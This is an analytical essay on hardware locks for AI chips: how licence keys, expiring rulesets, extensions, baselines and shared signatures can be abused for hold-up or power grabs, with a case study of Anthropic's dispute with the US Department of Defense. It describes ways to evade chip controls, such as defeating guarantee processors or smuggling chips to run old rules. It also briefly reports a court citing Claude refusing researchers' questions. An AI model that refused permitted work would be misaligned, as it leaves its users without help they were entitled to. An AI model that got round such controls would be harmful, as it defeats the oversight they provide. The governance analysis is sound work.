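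| The chips fall back to a baseline ruleset | Any group that can block a licence, but only over work above the baseline | A plot that fits within the baseline |

Chips that stop by default can still be easy to keep running if few signatures are needed. In their paper on international security, Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of a set of major states might be enough. Anyone's chips would then stop only if every state in the set refused, which they count as a protection against abuse. But the rule also removes nearly all the protection against a grab, because a host government in the set could license itself.

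### Rules that expire

A veto over new rules is milder than a veto over licences only while the old rules last, and in the flexHEG proposal they run out. A flexHEG chip sits in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small *guarantee processor*, which enforces a set of rules. One rule might block the training of any model above a certain size until the model passes safety tests. The simple version in the appendix to Aarne and Petrie works like this:

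1. Every approver must sign an update to the rules before a chip will install it. The manufacturer loads the approvers' public keys into the guarantee processor during assembly.
2. Each update has a lifetime, for example three months, which the update itself specifies and a clock on the device measures. When it runs out, the chip locks down until its owner installs a newer update.
3. A smaller group of approvers, such as a majority, can extend the lifetime of the current update.

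The expiry date is meant to make owners accept new restrictions. Aarne and Petrie consider an alternative in which owners prove which version they run and face retaliation if they fall behind. This leaves a loophole whether or not chips can return to older versions. If they can, an owner can prove that it has installed the new rules and then go back. If they can't, a state can delay the update until everyone else has installed it, and is then the only one still able to break the new rules. An expiry date limits how long that advantage lasts.

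If the lock is meant to stop a power grab, the lifetime of each licence or update also determines how long plotters can keep using the chips after the holders turn against them. If the holders withdraw consent on a random day, the chips keep working for half a lifetime on average, which is three and a half days for a weekly licence and about six and a half weeks for a three-month update. But weekly licences give a holder 52 chances a year to demand something in return for consent, compared with four for quarterly ones.

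Aarne and Petrie expect the first licences to last about a month, so that approvers can fix bugs quickly, and later ones to last longer. Lifetimes might have to become shorter again if AI development speeds up. In *Part II* of the proposal, Petrie and Aarne (2025) add that frequent renewal burdens operators, especially at sites that keep their chips off the internet for security. They suggest data diodes, one-way links that could carry licences in without letting any data out.

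They also describe a way to let the rules and the licences expire on different schedules. Each licence could specify a minimum version of the rules, and a chip with an older version would stop even if its licence was otherwise valid. The rules could then last for years, while weekly licences would force owners to adopt an urgent change within days. Whoever signed the licences could also force an update on an unwilling owner, so the designer would have to make the rule for issuing licences as strict as the purpose requires.

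Signing early would take some pressure off the talks. If approvers signed each three-month update two months before the old one ran out, a refusal would leave two months for diplomacy before any chip stopped, though plotters could also use the chips during that time.

### Fewer signatures to extend than to change

Without the extension in the third step, a disagreement over the next update would lock down every flexHEG chip. Aarne and Petrie warn that approvers could use this to extract excessive concessions. They introduce the extension so that no single approver can hold "the entire system hostage".

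An extension is also a licence to keep using rules that the others have abandoned. Suppose new evidence of danger persuades all three approvers to sign a stricter update. One of them then secretly signs an extension of the old rules and uses it in some of its own data centres. The chips there have no way of detecting that a newer update exists. With three approvers, the possible rules for extension compare as follows:

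| Signatures needed to extend | Smallest group that can hold the system hostage | Smallest group that can secretly extend the old rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 3 approvers | 1 approver |
| 2 of 3 | 2 approvers | 2 approvers |
| 3 of 3 | 1 approver | 3 approvers |

As with grabs and refusals, only adding approvers can improve both columns. If an extension requires approval from three of five approvers, each kind of abuse also takes three of them.

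Aarne and Petrie point out that in a group of three, even a majority rule lets two approvers team up to make demands of the third. The two could keep their own chips running by signing an extension, installing it in their own data centres and withholding the file from the third state.

They also report an argument in favour of hostage-taking, which is that some approvers could use the threat to make the others share the benefits of AI more fairly or accept a higher safety standard. But the same group could also use it to demand something unrelated to AI, such as a fishing quota.

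When the old rules are easy to extend and one approver refuses an update, the other side loses only the difference between the old rules and the new ones. That loss is small if the update tidies up a definition, but large if it closes a dangerous gap. In that case, the approver most content with the old rules can demand the most in return for its approval.

That approver may also be the plotter. Suppose a government has found that the existing rules allow it to use its cluster against its opponents, and the other two approvers want to change those rules. The government can veto the change and, if one signature is enough for an extension, keep extending the old rules on its own indefinitely. If an extension took two of the three signatures, it would need an accomplice every three months. A lock meant to stop a power grab by one of the approvers therefore needs to require at least two signatures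 for an extension, and preferably have a longer list of approvers.

### An approver that has escaped the rules

Aarne and Petrie describe a worse case, in which an approver finds a way around the guarantee processors on its own chips and so no longer needs anyone's updates. When the current update is about to expire, it refuses to sign the next one. If there is no provision for an extension, everyone else's chips lock down, and the state that cheated has the only AI industry still running. It is hard to think of anything the others could offer that would be worth more to the cheater than this freeze.

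If any two of the three approvers can extend the old rules, the two that aren't cheating can keep their chips running. But they can't repair the flaw, because a repair is an update and needs the cheater's signature. They have to keep obeying rules that the cheater ignores. Aarne and Petrie think the mere possibility of this disadvantage could make such an agreement unacceptable to many key states.

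One partial remedy is to require fewer signatures for repairs than for new rules. Petrie and Aarne similarly suggest requiring a supermajority for changes to the whole system and a smaller majority for changing a parameter within a set range. A chip can check whether a number is within a range, but not whether new software only fixes a flaw or also slows down one country's chips. If approvers could pass anything they called a repair, they could get around the veto.

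How tempting would it be to cheat? Aarne and Petrie offer a small model with two rival blocs. Each bloc values keeping to the agreement at 1 and winning an AI race at W. A race ends in a catastrophe for both with probability p. Otherwise, the bloc that broke the agreement first wins with probability q. Losing is worth nothing, the same as a catastrophe. Cheating pays if

W × (1 − p) × q > 1

They take W = 1.5 and p = 10% as reasonable values, which makes cheating worthwhile only if q is above 74%. They compare two kinds of agreement. Under an agreement based on verification, chips produce proof of how they have been used, but no outsider can stop them. If one bloc discovers that the other has cheated, it can drop the agreement at once, so q stays near 50%. The left side is then 0.675, and cheating isn't worthwhile. Under an agreement based on enforced rules, the honest bloc's chips stay bound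 by the rules even after the cheating is discovered, so q is higher.

If a cheater that can also withhold its signature has a 90% chance of winning, the left side rises to about 1.2 and cheating becomes worthwhile. Only a chance of catastrophe above 26% would deter it. These numbers are guesses, and the model overstates the fear of racing, as Aarne and Petrie admit, because most governments would rather lose to a rival state than die in a catastrophe. A more reliable conclusion is that cheating becomes more attractive the more damage a cheater's refusal can do to everyone else.

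Two arrangements avoid the problem because no party has a signature it can withhold. One is the agreement based on verification, though Aarne and Petrie note that it could collapse suddenly, since every state would still have large amounts of unrestricted compute. The other is what Petrie and colleagues call binding commitments. Each owner irrevocably commits its own chips to a set of rules for a fixed time and proves to the others that it has done so. Owners renew before their commitments run out, so a party that plans to leave gives some warning by not renewing.

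A binding commitment can't be used for hold-up, because the chips keep running without any other party's consent. It might also restrain a future power grab, if an outgoing government committed the national cluster for longer than its successor's term. But the chip would have to detect the forbidden use without help. Aarne and Petrie observe that whether a use is malicious often depends on what people do with the result rather than on the computation. For example, much the same program can produce a list of people to arrest or a list of people to vaccinate.

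### Proving which rules a chip is running

Two of the technical remedies address secret extensions. In *remote attestation*, a chip signs a statement of which version it has loaded, and anyone with the right public key can check it. Combined with a block on returning to older versions, this would let approvers confirm that a data centre had moved to the new rules.

Attestation can cover only the chips that respond. Aarne and Petrie describe an approver that smuggles some of its chips to a secret data centre, reports them as lost in transit, and runs them under the old rules. Issuing a separate licence for each chip would let the other approvers cut off the missing ones, but it would also let a holder single out one owner.

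The other remedy changes the approvers' signing equipment. Each approver's private key would be kept in its own guarantee processor, which would add a serial number or time stamp to everything it signed and keep a record. The processor could then never sign two updates, or an update and an extension, with conflicting dates. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

If the only copy of an approver's key is inside one device, a fire or a false tamper alarm destroys the key. If a spare device holds the same key, each device keeps its own record, so an approver can sign the update on one and the extension on the other. Petrie and Aarne note that anyone can prove an approver signed something by showing the signature, but proving that it did not sign would probably take evidence from every device that holds the key.

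The remedy also depends on the same technology that, in the worst case, somebody has broken. A state that can defeat the guarantee processor on its AI chips may well be able to defeat the one in its signing office, where it has all the time and privacy it needs.

### A baseline that no refusal can remove

A *baseline ruleset* is the restricted set of computations that a chip still allows after its permission has expired. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights, since no approver or licensing authority could take these computations away. Petrie and colleagues suggest two things it could contain:

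- Any computation at all, provided that the chip can confirm that it belongs to a small cluster. The cluster's connection to the outside must also be too slow for it to work as part of a larger one.
- Particular jobs that some authority has signed as safe, such as running a given model with given safeguards, or a common scientific simulation. Nobody could withdraw this approval later.

A baseline weakens hold-up because it leaves the user something to fall back on. The user abandoned the earlier run, worth 100, because it cost 30 to prepare and needed three signatures. If the baseline allows a smaller version worth 60, using the same preparation, the parties bargain over only the remaining 40. If the four of them split it equally, each holder gets 10 instead of 25, and the user gets 70, or 40 after paying for the preparation.

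Aarne and Petrie think a generous enough baseline might remove the need for extensions, because an expired update would no longer be a disaster. States might also accept a k-of-n vote on new rules, since an outvoted state could fall back on the baseline. Aarne and Petrie doubt that a major state would accept being shut out of frontier AI research indefinitely.

The main drawback is that mistakes in the baseline last as long as the chips do. A baseline has to work without anyone's consent, so nobody can force owners to replace it. Petrie and Aarne conclude that if researchers found a security flaw in the baseline, only owners who cooperated would get the fix, and an owner who wanted to exploit the flaw would not. Approved jobs carry a similar risk because, as Petrie and colleagues warn, a model's dangers may not become clear until long after its release, by which time the approval is permanent.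 If a single state could sign such approvals for itself, it could avoid the common rules one job at a time.

Deciding how much the baseline should allow is also difficult. If it allows too much, the remaining rules restrict very little, and if it allows too little, it is practically useless. Aarne and Petrie expect the technology to be very hard to build into early versions and think engineers might add it later. Adding it to chips already in use would mean persuading the approvers to give up some of their own power.

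Plotters would have the baseline too, and its allowance for small clusters would cover any part of a plot that needs only a few chips. Petrie and colleagues regard restrictions at that scale as largely futile, because a determined actor can always get some chips without a lock. The approved jobs are a larger loophole, because they could run on clusters of any size. The safeguards on an approved model would have to stop a government from running it on a million chips to sort through its opponents' messages.

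Aarne and Petrie also give an argument for leaving the veto in place. If AI development could endanger everyone, perhaps it should go ahead only with the consent of all major parties. They think this would be easier to accept if designers could separate research chips from the chips that run finished systems. Approvers would then keep a full veto over research, while hospitals and power grids would use chips whose baseline allowed ordinary use but not research.

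This split would spare the public most of the harm from a refusal, but it would work better for a treaty on AI development than for preventing a power grab. Plotters who already have a capable model would want to run it, and the baseline would protect the running of finished models.

### Rules that can only loosen

A *ratchet* is a restriction under which each update to the rules may allow more than the last one but never less. Aarne and Petrie point out that designers could get this effect by never forcing anyone to update. Owners would then install only the updates that gave them new options.

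Under a ratchet, an approver can refuse to add to an owner's permitted uses but cannot take any away. A later refusal therefore does no harm to a data-centre owner who bought chips for the uses allowed on the day of purchase. An owner who bought them hoping for looser rules is at risk, because an approver could demand something in return for loosening them, and a rival approver that wanted a freeze could refuse every time.

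The drawbacks are severe. Approvers couldn't add a restriction when new evidence showed a danger, or force owners to install a repair. A flaw that let owners do something forbidden would in effect give them a permanent right to do it. No one could add a licence requirement later either, so a state that wanted outside keyholders on its clusters would have to include them from the first day.

Under a ratchet, which only allows rules to be loosened, the initial rules would have to be very strict. Aarne and Petrie can imagine this after a major AI incident that convinced governments of the danger but left them unsure of its extent. The first rules would ban every job above a moderate amount of computation, and approvers would then add exceptions for jobs they knew to be safe. Almost all of the world's compute would lack the restrictions at first, so the new chips might go first to data centres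 that ran approved models. Research would stay on hold, then resume gradually on restricted chips. Better algorithms could eventually make jobs below the original limit dangerous too, and the limit could not be lowered.

A broader idea is to write other limits on future rules into the chips, such as a ban on rules that disadvantage a particular state. Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone can state such a limit precisely enough for a chip to apply it.

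### Lost keys

In November 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) could not decrypt the results of its own board election. It had scheduled voting for seven seats from 13 October to 14 November, using Helios, an online system that encrypts votes. The three members of the election committee each held part of the decryption key, and all three parts were needed to produce a result.

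According to the association's statement, which Gutmann (2025) forwarded to a cryptography mailing list in *When your security is too secure*, the arrangement was meant to stop any two trustees from colluding to determine the outcome or read individual votes. One trustee had then "irretrievably lost" his private key, an honest mistake that made it technically impossible to obtain the result. heise online's *WTF* remarked that the professionals had apparently considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out.

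The association started a new election at once. Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) reported that any two of the three trustees could now decrypt the result. Moti Yung, who had lost the key, resigned as a trustee, and Michel Abdalla replaced him, according to NDTV. Abdalla was the association's president, and his own term was among those about to end.

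A reader of Schneier on Security noticed that the new rule lets two trustees collude, which the old rule was meant to prevent. Another reader recommended five trustees with a threshold of three. By the formula for counting keys, four trustees (2 + 1 + 1) with the same threshold are enough to withstand two colluders and one lost key.

The association suffered some weeks of delay and some embarrassment, but its members could vote again with new keys. Owners of locked chips can't start again as easily. The chips accept only signatures that match the public keys already inside them, so in the worst case the hardware becomes permanently unusable.

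A little carelessness is enough to cause this. The table shows how the risk adds up over ten years if each holder has a 2% chance of losing its key in any given year, which is an invented figure.

| Rule | Chance of a permanent lockout if nobody replaces lost keys | Chance if the remaining holders replace lost keys once a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3-of-3 | 45% | 45% |
| 3-of-4 | 16% | 2.3% |
| 2-of-3 | 8.8% | 1.2% |
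| 3-of-5 | 4.6% | 0.08% |

Under the 3-of-3 rule, the holders can't replace a lost key, because they can't approve a new key without the old one. The flexHEG approvers are in this position, since they must all sign every update. If one of them lost its key, the others could keep extending the old rules but could never change them, and those rules would stay in force, flaws included, until the chips wore out. Spare copies of each key would prevent most such accidents, but each extra copy would make theft easier.

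Lost keys make hold-up easier long before enough are lost to cause a lockout. Under a 3-of-5 rule, it normally takes three refusals to stop the chips. After one key is lost, two refusals are enough, and after two are lost, each remaining holder has a veto. A holder might also pretend to have lost its key, which would have the same effect as refusing to sign a licence but attract less blame.

FlexHEG chips would at least allow a lost key to be replaced, unlike a design with the keys hardwired into the circuit. Petrie and Aarne explain that an update can change who may sign later updates and how many signatures they need. In their sample code, the chip checks each signature against its stored list of signers, ignores duplicates and accepts the update once it has counted the required number of valid signatures, k. To replace a lost key, k of the remaining holders sign an update with a new list.

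Three plotters under a 3-of-5 rule could use the same procedure to replace the other two holders with their friends. Without the replacements, they could license a power grab only while all three kept signing. With them, the licenses could continue even if two of the three plotters changed their minds. A designer can prevent this by requiring four signatures to change the list of holders and three for everything else. The holders could then replace one lost key but not two, so they would have to replace the first promptly.

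Chips in storage complicate any handover. A chip that missed the handover update still has the old list of keys, so it will reject anything that only the new holders have signed. Its owner has to install that update before any later ones. Until then, the chip will still accept the old keys, so a former government that kept copies of enough of them could sign new rules for it years after leaving office.

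## Stopping a refusal from being aimed at one rival

A keyholder's signature might permit a single job, a single chip or every locked chip in the world. A keyholder that can refuse a rival's chips while its own keep running loses almost nothing by refusing. If it can only refuse everybody, its own data centres stop too. A designer can therefore make some refusals more damaging to the keyholder by widening what each signature covers, without changing the number of keys.

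### Licences made for one chip

In Petrie's off-switch, each licence is valid only for a random number from one security block, so a licence for one chip does not work on any other. Whoever signs the licences can therefore withhold them from any chip they choose.

Many supporters of such locks want the power to refuse licences selectively. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a system that could renew licences automatically in normal times but refuse a chip that had moved to a prohibited country or had links to a banned user. Aarne and Petrie think selective refusal would also be useful in treaties, because provably refusing to license chips that a government had reported lost would reassure the other parties.

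*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists a narrower kind of permission, in which a verifier approves each workload before the chips will run it. A hostile verifier could refuse a rival's most important training run and approve everything else. It could also learn how the run works, since it might need substantial access to the owner's algorithms.

Precautions against key theft can make it easier to aim a refusal at one country. Petrie suggests using different signing keys for different batches of chips, so that a stolen key unlocks only one batch. But if a whole batch goes to one country, the holders of that batch's key can shut down that country's chips and no others. Aarne and Petrie recommend giving each customer a random mix of devices, so that someone who had tampered with a batch could not arrange to buy it. This would also prevent any batch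 key from covering only one customer's chips.

### One signature for every chip

In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a lock that cannot single anyone out. Industrial AI hardware, but not consumer devices, would contain a trusted chip that let it keep running only if it received three signatures every week. They would come from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties, and all three would have to sign. In practice it could work like this:

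1. Each week the three bodies sign one message saying that chips may run.
2. They publish the signatures, and any owner can copy them.
3. Every chip checks them against the same three public keys.

Because the same signatures work everywhere, nobody could authorise one device without authorising the rest. The bodies might still try to send the signatures privately to owners they favoured. Buterin proposes an optional safeguard in which chips require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures have appeared on a blockchain, a public record that other owners could read too.

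A shared signature can't be matched to each chip's random number, so the chips need another way to detect that last week's signature is out of date. A clock would work if owners could not turn it back.

Buterin wants an emergency pause button that would cut the world's available compute by 90% to 99% for one or two years if AI systems started to do things that risked catastrophe. He would turn to it only if he became convinced that legal liability was not enough, and he calls both remedies temporary. He repeated the idea in December 2025 in reply to Senator Bernie Sanders, who wanted a moratorium on data centres, according to Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call*.

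His reasons for treating every chip alike are partly political. He thinks militaries are the most likely to cause an AI catastrophe, and he expects any shutdown that relies on law alone to end up exempting them. He also criticises export controls for relying on trust in only one side, and would rather "limit everyone on an equal footing". Such a lock would address part of Beijing's complaint about Nvidia's chips, since a switch that turned off Chinese data centres would also turn off American ones.

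The scheme protects chip owners better than renters. As Ansari notes, a cloud company can already suspend a customer's account, and the customer's main defence is to move to a provider in another jurisdiction.

### What a general refusal costs the refuser

All three bodies must sign, so each is a veto holder over all the world's industrial AI compute. What deters a holder from using that veto is the loss of its own locked chips, and some holders have few or none. Suppose that state A owns 60 gigawatts of locked compute, state B owns 35 and state C owns 5, while an international body owns none. With the earlier estimate of $154 million for an idle week at a one-gigawatt site, a week's general refusal would cost:

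| Who refuses | Cost to the refuser | Cost to everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| State A | $9.2 billion | $6.2 billion |
| State B | $5.4 billion | $10.0 billion |
| State C | $0.8 billion | $14.6 billion |
| International body | None directly | $15.4 billion |

If A could refuse B's chips alone, it would impose the same $5.4 billion loss on B and lose nothing itself. If each signature must cover all chips or none, refusing costs A $9.2 billion a week. This rule barely deters C, and it deters the international body only because a refusal would anger its members. Buterin gives all three signatures to international bodies. Giving them to states with large clusters would make refusing hurt the signer more, but those states are also best equipped for a grab.

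The all-or-nothing signature also changes who would want a freeze. A rival that hopes its AI industry will pull ahead gains little from a freeze that stops its own chips too, unless it has a large stock of older chips without locks. A freeze would still serve a state that has no AI industry and only wants to keep others from getting further ahead.

A holder can still extract concessions because it can refuse everybody while making its demand of only one party. Suppose C withholds its signature until A cuts a tariff on C's steel. B has no interest in the tariff, but it's losing $5.4 billion a week and would probably press A to give in. A chip-by-chip refusal would have left B out of the dispute. C can also time its refusal for the week when A's biggest training run is nearly finished and C's own chips are mostly idle.

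An all-or-nothing signature has another drawback if the lock is meant to stop a power grab. Suppose a government turns its one-gigawatt cluster against its opponents. With chip-by-chip licences, the holders could stop that cluster alone, and a four-week stoppage would waste about $600 million of its useful life. With a shared signature, the cluster runs on the same weekly permission as every hospital's chips, so the holders could stop it only by stopping the whole world's AI. Four weeks of that would waste about $62 billion across the 100 gigawatts in the example. If no holder is willing to do that, the plotters can keep running the cluster without an accomplice among the holders.

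An all-or-nothing signature doesn't require a 3-of-3 rule. A 3-of-5 rule would make extraction by a single holder much harder, but stopping a grab would then require three holders to refuse, each willing to accept blame for a worldwide stoppage.

### A licence from any one of several states

Under the *any-one rule* that Aarne and Petrie suggest, licences stay specific to each device, but a signature from any one of several major states is enough. Petrie and colleagues also mention stricter settings, in which a majority or all of the governments must sign, as a way to ensure international accountability.

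Under the any-one rule, a licence from any one of three states, A, B or C, is enough to keep chips running. If a company in C offends A, both A and B can refuse to license its chips, but C can still do so, so no state in the set can lose its compute against its will. An owner in a fourth country can ask each of the three in turn, and competition among them should keep the price of a licence low. The same competition undermines export controls, because chips smuggled out of A will run if either B or C is willing to license them.

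A's government could also license its own cluster for a power grab, even if B and C refused. The lock might still stop a company or a general inside A from staging a coup, since A's government would refuse to license the plotters' chips. But B and C would also have to refuse, and a hostile B might be glad to license them.

The next table illustrates the choice with invented figures, like those in the five-key example. It assumes that B and C each have a 10% chance of helping a grab by A and a 10% chance of wrongly refusing A's chips, independently of each other.

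| Signatures required | Chance that A can license its own grab | Chance that A wrongly loses its compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 of 3 | 19% | 1% |
| 3 of 3 | 1% | 19% |

A designer could keep the any-one rule but forbid states to license their own chips. A would then need approval from B or C, as it does under the 2-of-3 rule. The ban would also require a reliable record of which state each chip belongs to, and A could evade the ban by registering its cluster in a friendly country.

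### Location checks that cannot tell chips apart

A chip can estimate where it is by timing replies from a *landmark*, a trusted server at a known place. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within five milliseconds of the request shows that the server is no more than 500 kilometres away. Under *region locking*, a chip shuts down if it can't show that it is close enough to an approved landmark. Aarne and Petrie think this would give the servers' owner some say over where people use chips, without letting it discriminate among devices.

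It works only if the landmark's operator can't tell which chip sent a message. Petrie and colleagues point out that an operator who can identify a chip can shut it down by not replying. They suggest anonymous messages, but an operator could undermine these by ignoring every message that doesn't identify its chip. They also suggest letting chips accept replies from landmarks run by several states. This is the any-one rule again, and it has the same weakness against a power grab, because a plotting government can always reply to its own chips.

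Anonymity also depends on many owners having chips in the same area. If a company owns the only large data centre within range of a landmark, an operator who switches off the landmark singles out that company. Countries are even easier to target, because all of a country's chips are in one region by definition. Location checks therefore do more to protect one company from being treated worse than its neighbours than to protect one state from another.

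### Rules that name nobody

A flexHEG ruleset would normally be the same for everyone. Petrie and colleagues see this as a protection because it makes it hard for whoever sets the rules to use them against one particular actor. But a group with enough votes could still pass a rule that throttles a type of chip or model used mainly by one state, which is the kind of rule that worries Aarne and Petrie.

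Trade negotiators have long known that a rule can single out a country without naming it. In the early 1900s, a German tariff set a lower duty on certain cattle reared at least 300 metres above sea level that spent at least a month a year grazing at 800 metres or higher. The tariff didn't mention Switzerland, but Swiss farmers could meet its terms and farmers in low-lying countries such as Denmark could not.

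In a compute version, suppose A's companies train their models on clusters of 200,000 chips, while B's and C's clusters never exceed 50,000. Citing safety, B and C pass a rule that slows down any cluster of more than 60,000 chips. The rule applies to every flexHEG chip in the world but slows down only A's.

Aarne and Petrie are right to doubt that anyone could program chips to reject rules aimed at one rival. A rule's effect depends on who owns which hardware and what they do with it, which a chip can't reliably find out. Even with perfect information, an unequal effect wouldn't prove bad faith. A limit on the largest training runs always falls hardest on the state that does the largest runs, whether its rivals fear an accident or want time to catch up. If chips rejected every rule with an unequal effect, they would block many sincere safety rules, but accepting them all would also let through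 rules meant to hold back a rival.

Buterin's scheme avoids this problem because its signatures only give chips permission to run and don't set rules. If the same chips also accepted rule updates, B and C could sign the weekly permission for everyone and still use the rules to slow A down. Giving each major state a veto over new rules would block this, and a baseline ruleset would limit the damage.

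### The designs compared

The table assumes three states with one key each. A "member" is one of these states, and an "accomplice" is another member that helps it carry out a grab.

| Design | Who can cut off one member's chips | Who can stop everyone's chips | Accomplices a member needs for a grab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for each chip, all three must sign | Either of the other two | Any one member | Two |
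| Licence for each chip, any two can sign | The other two together | Any two members | One |
| Licence for each chip, any one can sign | Nobody | All three together | None |
| One weekly signature for all chips, all three must sign (Buterin's rule, with states as signers) | Nobody | Any one member | None, unless another member will stop everyone's chips |
| One weekly signature for all chips, any two can sign | Nobody | Any two members | None, unless both other members will stop everyone's chips |
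| Anonymous location checks, any member's landmark will do | Nobody, if the member has a landmark of its own in range | All three together | None |
| Common rules, any two can change them | The other two together, by indirect targeting | Any two members | None, or one if the rules forbid the computation |

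## Telling a justified refusal from a hold-up, and overriding it

The chips cannot detect why a holder refuses, so the other parties have to judge a refusal by what the holder asks for, what it gains and how it responds to an offer. If they decide that it is a hold-up, they need a way to run the chips without that holder's consent. People planning to seize control will look for the same method.

### Four questions about a refusal

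1. Is the holder's demand tied to the risk that the key guards against?
2. Would the holder sign if that risk went away?
3. Does the holder gain from the stoppage?
4. Does it give reasons that others can check?

The table applies these questions to the ally's two refusals on the two-key lock and to a rival state that wants a freeze but claims to fear a grab.

| Question | Ally objects to the arrests | Ally wants a fishing quota | Rival wants a freeze |
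|---|---|---|---|
| Demand tied to the risk? | Yes, it wants the arrests to stop | No | On paper |
| Would it sign if the risk went away? | Yes | Only once it has the quota | No, it finds another objection |
| Gain from the stoppage? | None | None, only from the concession | Its own industry catches up |
| Reasons others can check? | Records of what the cluster ran | It alleges no risk | Vague, or secret |

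The most useful question is whether the holder would sign if the risk were removed, because the other parties can test the answer. If a holder says it fears a surveillance programme, the owner can let inspectors whom both sides trust examine the workload. A holder with that worry will then sign, while one that wants a freeze will raise a new objection. Owners can also abuse the offer by showing the inspectors a harmless job and running the real one elsewhere.

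A veto holder's gain from the stoppage is much weaker evidence of a hold-up. A rival state can profit from its neighbour's idle chips and also fear a coup there, so the gain is a reason to examine its evidence more closely, not to ignore it. Requiring checkable reasons also has a limit, since an ally might know about the arrests from one informant in the ministry, whom a published explanation would expose. The ally could show its evidence to a few judges from countries that hold no key, but they would have to keep it secret.

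If hold-ups are much more common than justified refusals, most of the refusals that pass these tests may still be hold-ups. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of every 1,000 refusals respond to a real plot and 950 are hold-ups. If four in five of the justified refusals pass, and one in ten of the hold-ups passes because the holder lies convincingly, then 40 justified refusals and 95 hold-ups pass.

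- Of the 135 refusals that pass, 40 are sincere, or about 30%.
- Of the 865 that fail, 10 are sincere, or about 1.2%.

Overriding every refusal that fails would therefore end 855 hold-ups and let 10 plots go ahead. If each hold-up would have idled a one-gigawatt site for four weeks, at the earlier estimate of $154 million a week, the override saves about $53 billion for each plot it lets through. A successful power grab in a large country would surely cost more. The comparison changes if the override grants only a baseline ruleset, because that would save much of the money while giving a plotter much less.

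### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The closest real case to a protective refusal is the dispute between Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War). Nobody in the dispute held a key to a compute lock, but the government accused the company of trying to seize a veto. One of the company's objections also concerned the surveillance of citizens, which is a reason for wanting such a lock.

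According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic's terms for the defence department had always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025, the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them and kept those two.

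Anthropic's chief executive gave the company's reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that AI can assemble scattered, legally purchased records into a full picture of anyone's life, and that the law has not caught up. He also wrote that current models are too unreliable for weapons that select and engage targets without human involvement. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

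The department's case was mainly about who decides. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February 2026 that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Three days later, he wrote that the company's true aim was to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Emil Michael, the under secretary who ran the talks, warned in a memo that Anthropic could disable or alter the model during a war. He also wrote that it had demanded an "approval role" in operations. He later said Anthropic's leaders had stated in December that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. Thayer (2026) makes a milder version of the argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, seeing a danger in any supplier of mission-critical AI that reserves control over lawful military uses.

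Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. When it didn't, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk". The designation became formal on 3 March under two laws.

On the first question, Anthropic does well. It asked for no money and no unrelated favour, and a government that wanted to crush its opponents would find mass surveillance very useful. The weapons limit rests more on product safety, which wouldn't by itself justify refusing a compute licence. The two sides also disagree about how wide the limits were. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Michael telling CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those terms would be much broader than the two limits in the court's undisputed facts.

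Anthropic would probably have dropped its objection on weapons if the risks had gone away. Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defence, and he offered joint research to make the models more reliable, which the department did not take up. On surveillance, he objected to the state of the law, which the department couldn't change by itself. According to WFMD, a Maryland radio station, the department's spokesman said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. The department could still have easily tested whether Anthropic wanted anything more by writing both statements into the contract. It objected on principle to a supplier adding to the law, but the talks continued even after the designation, and on 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very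 close here".

The refusal cost Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the company told the courts that it might lose hundreds of millions or billions of dollars in cancelled contracts. The refusal may have improved its reputation. Michael accused it of using the talks for publicity, and Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that public use of Claude surged afterwards. But Amodei offered to help the department move to another supplier, which a company trying to hold it up would be unlikely to do.

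Others could check most of Anthropic's reasons. The department runs its own tests on models, and the gap in surveillance law is public record. Judge Rita Lin in California was less convinced by the government's reasons, which she found consisted of Michael's four-page memo. The government had also backed away from the memo's main claim, since Anthropic could not reach a model once the department had deployed it. In MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former officials note that the formal finding came four days after Hegseth's announcement and write that "conclusion first and justification later is the hallmark of pretext."

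The refusal looks sincere on these tests. But the tests only assess motives, and the department's best argument is about authority, since voters can remove a president who misuses AI but never chose Anthropic's directors. To meet that objection for a compute lock, a law or treaty would have to give the veto holders their right to refuse before any dispute began.

### Two courts, two questions

On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. One of the two laws defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage a system, and she found no sign of that. She also found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism.

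On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority did not dispute Lin's finding about motive, but held that that law requires no hostile intent, only a reasonable belief that relying on Claude was risky. The majority cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a potential operation would break its terms. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals, and that the court gave weight to the company's theoretical ability to push updates.

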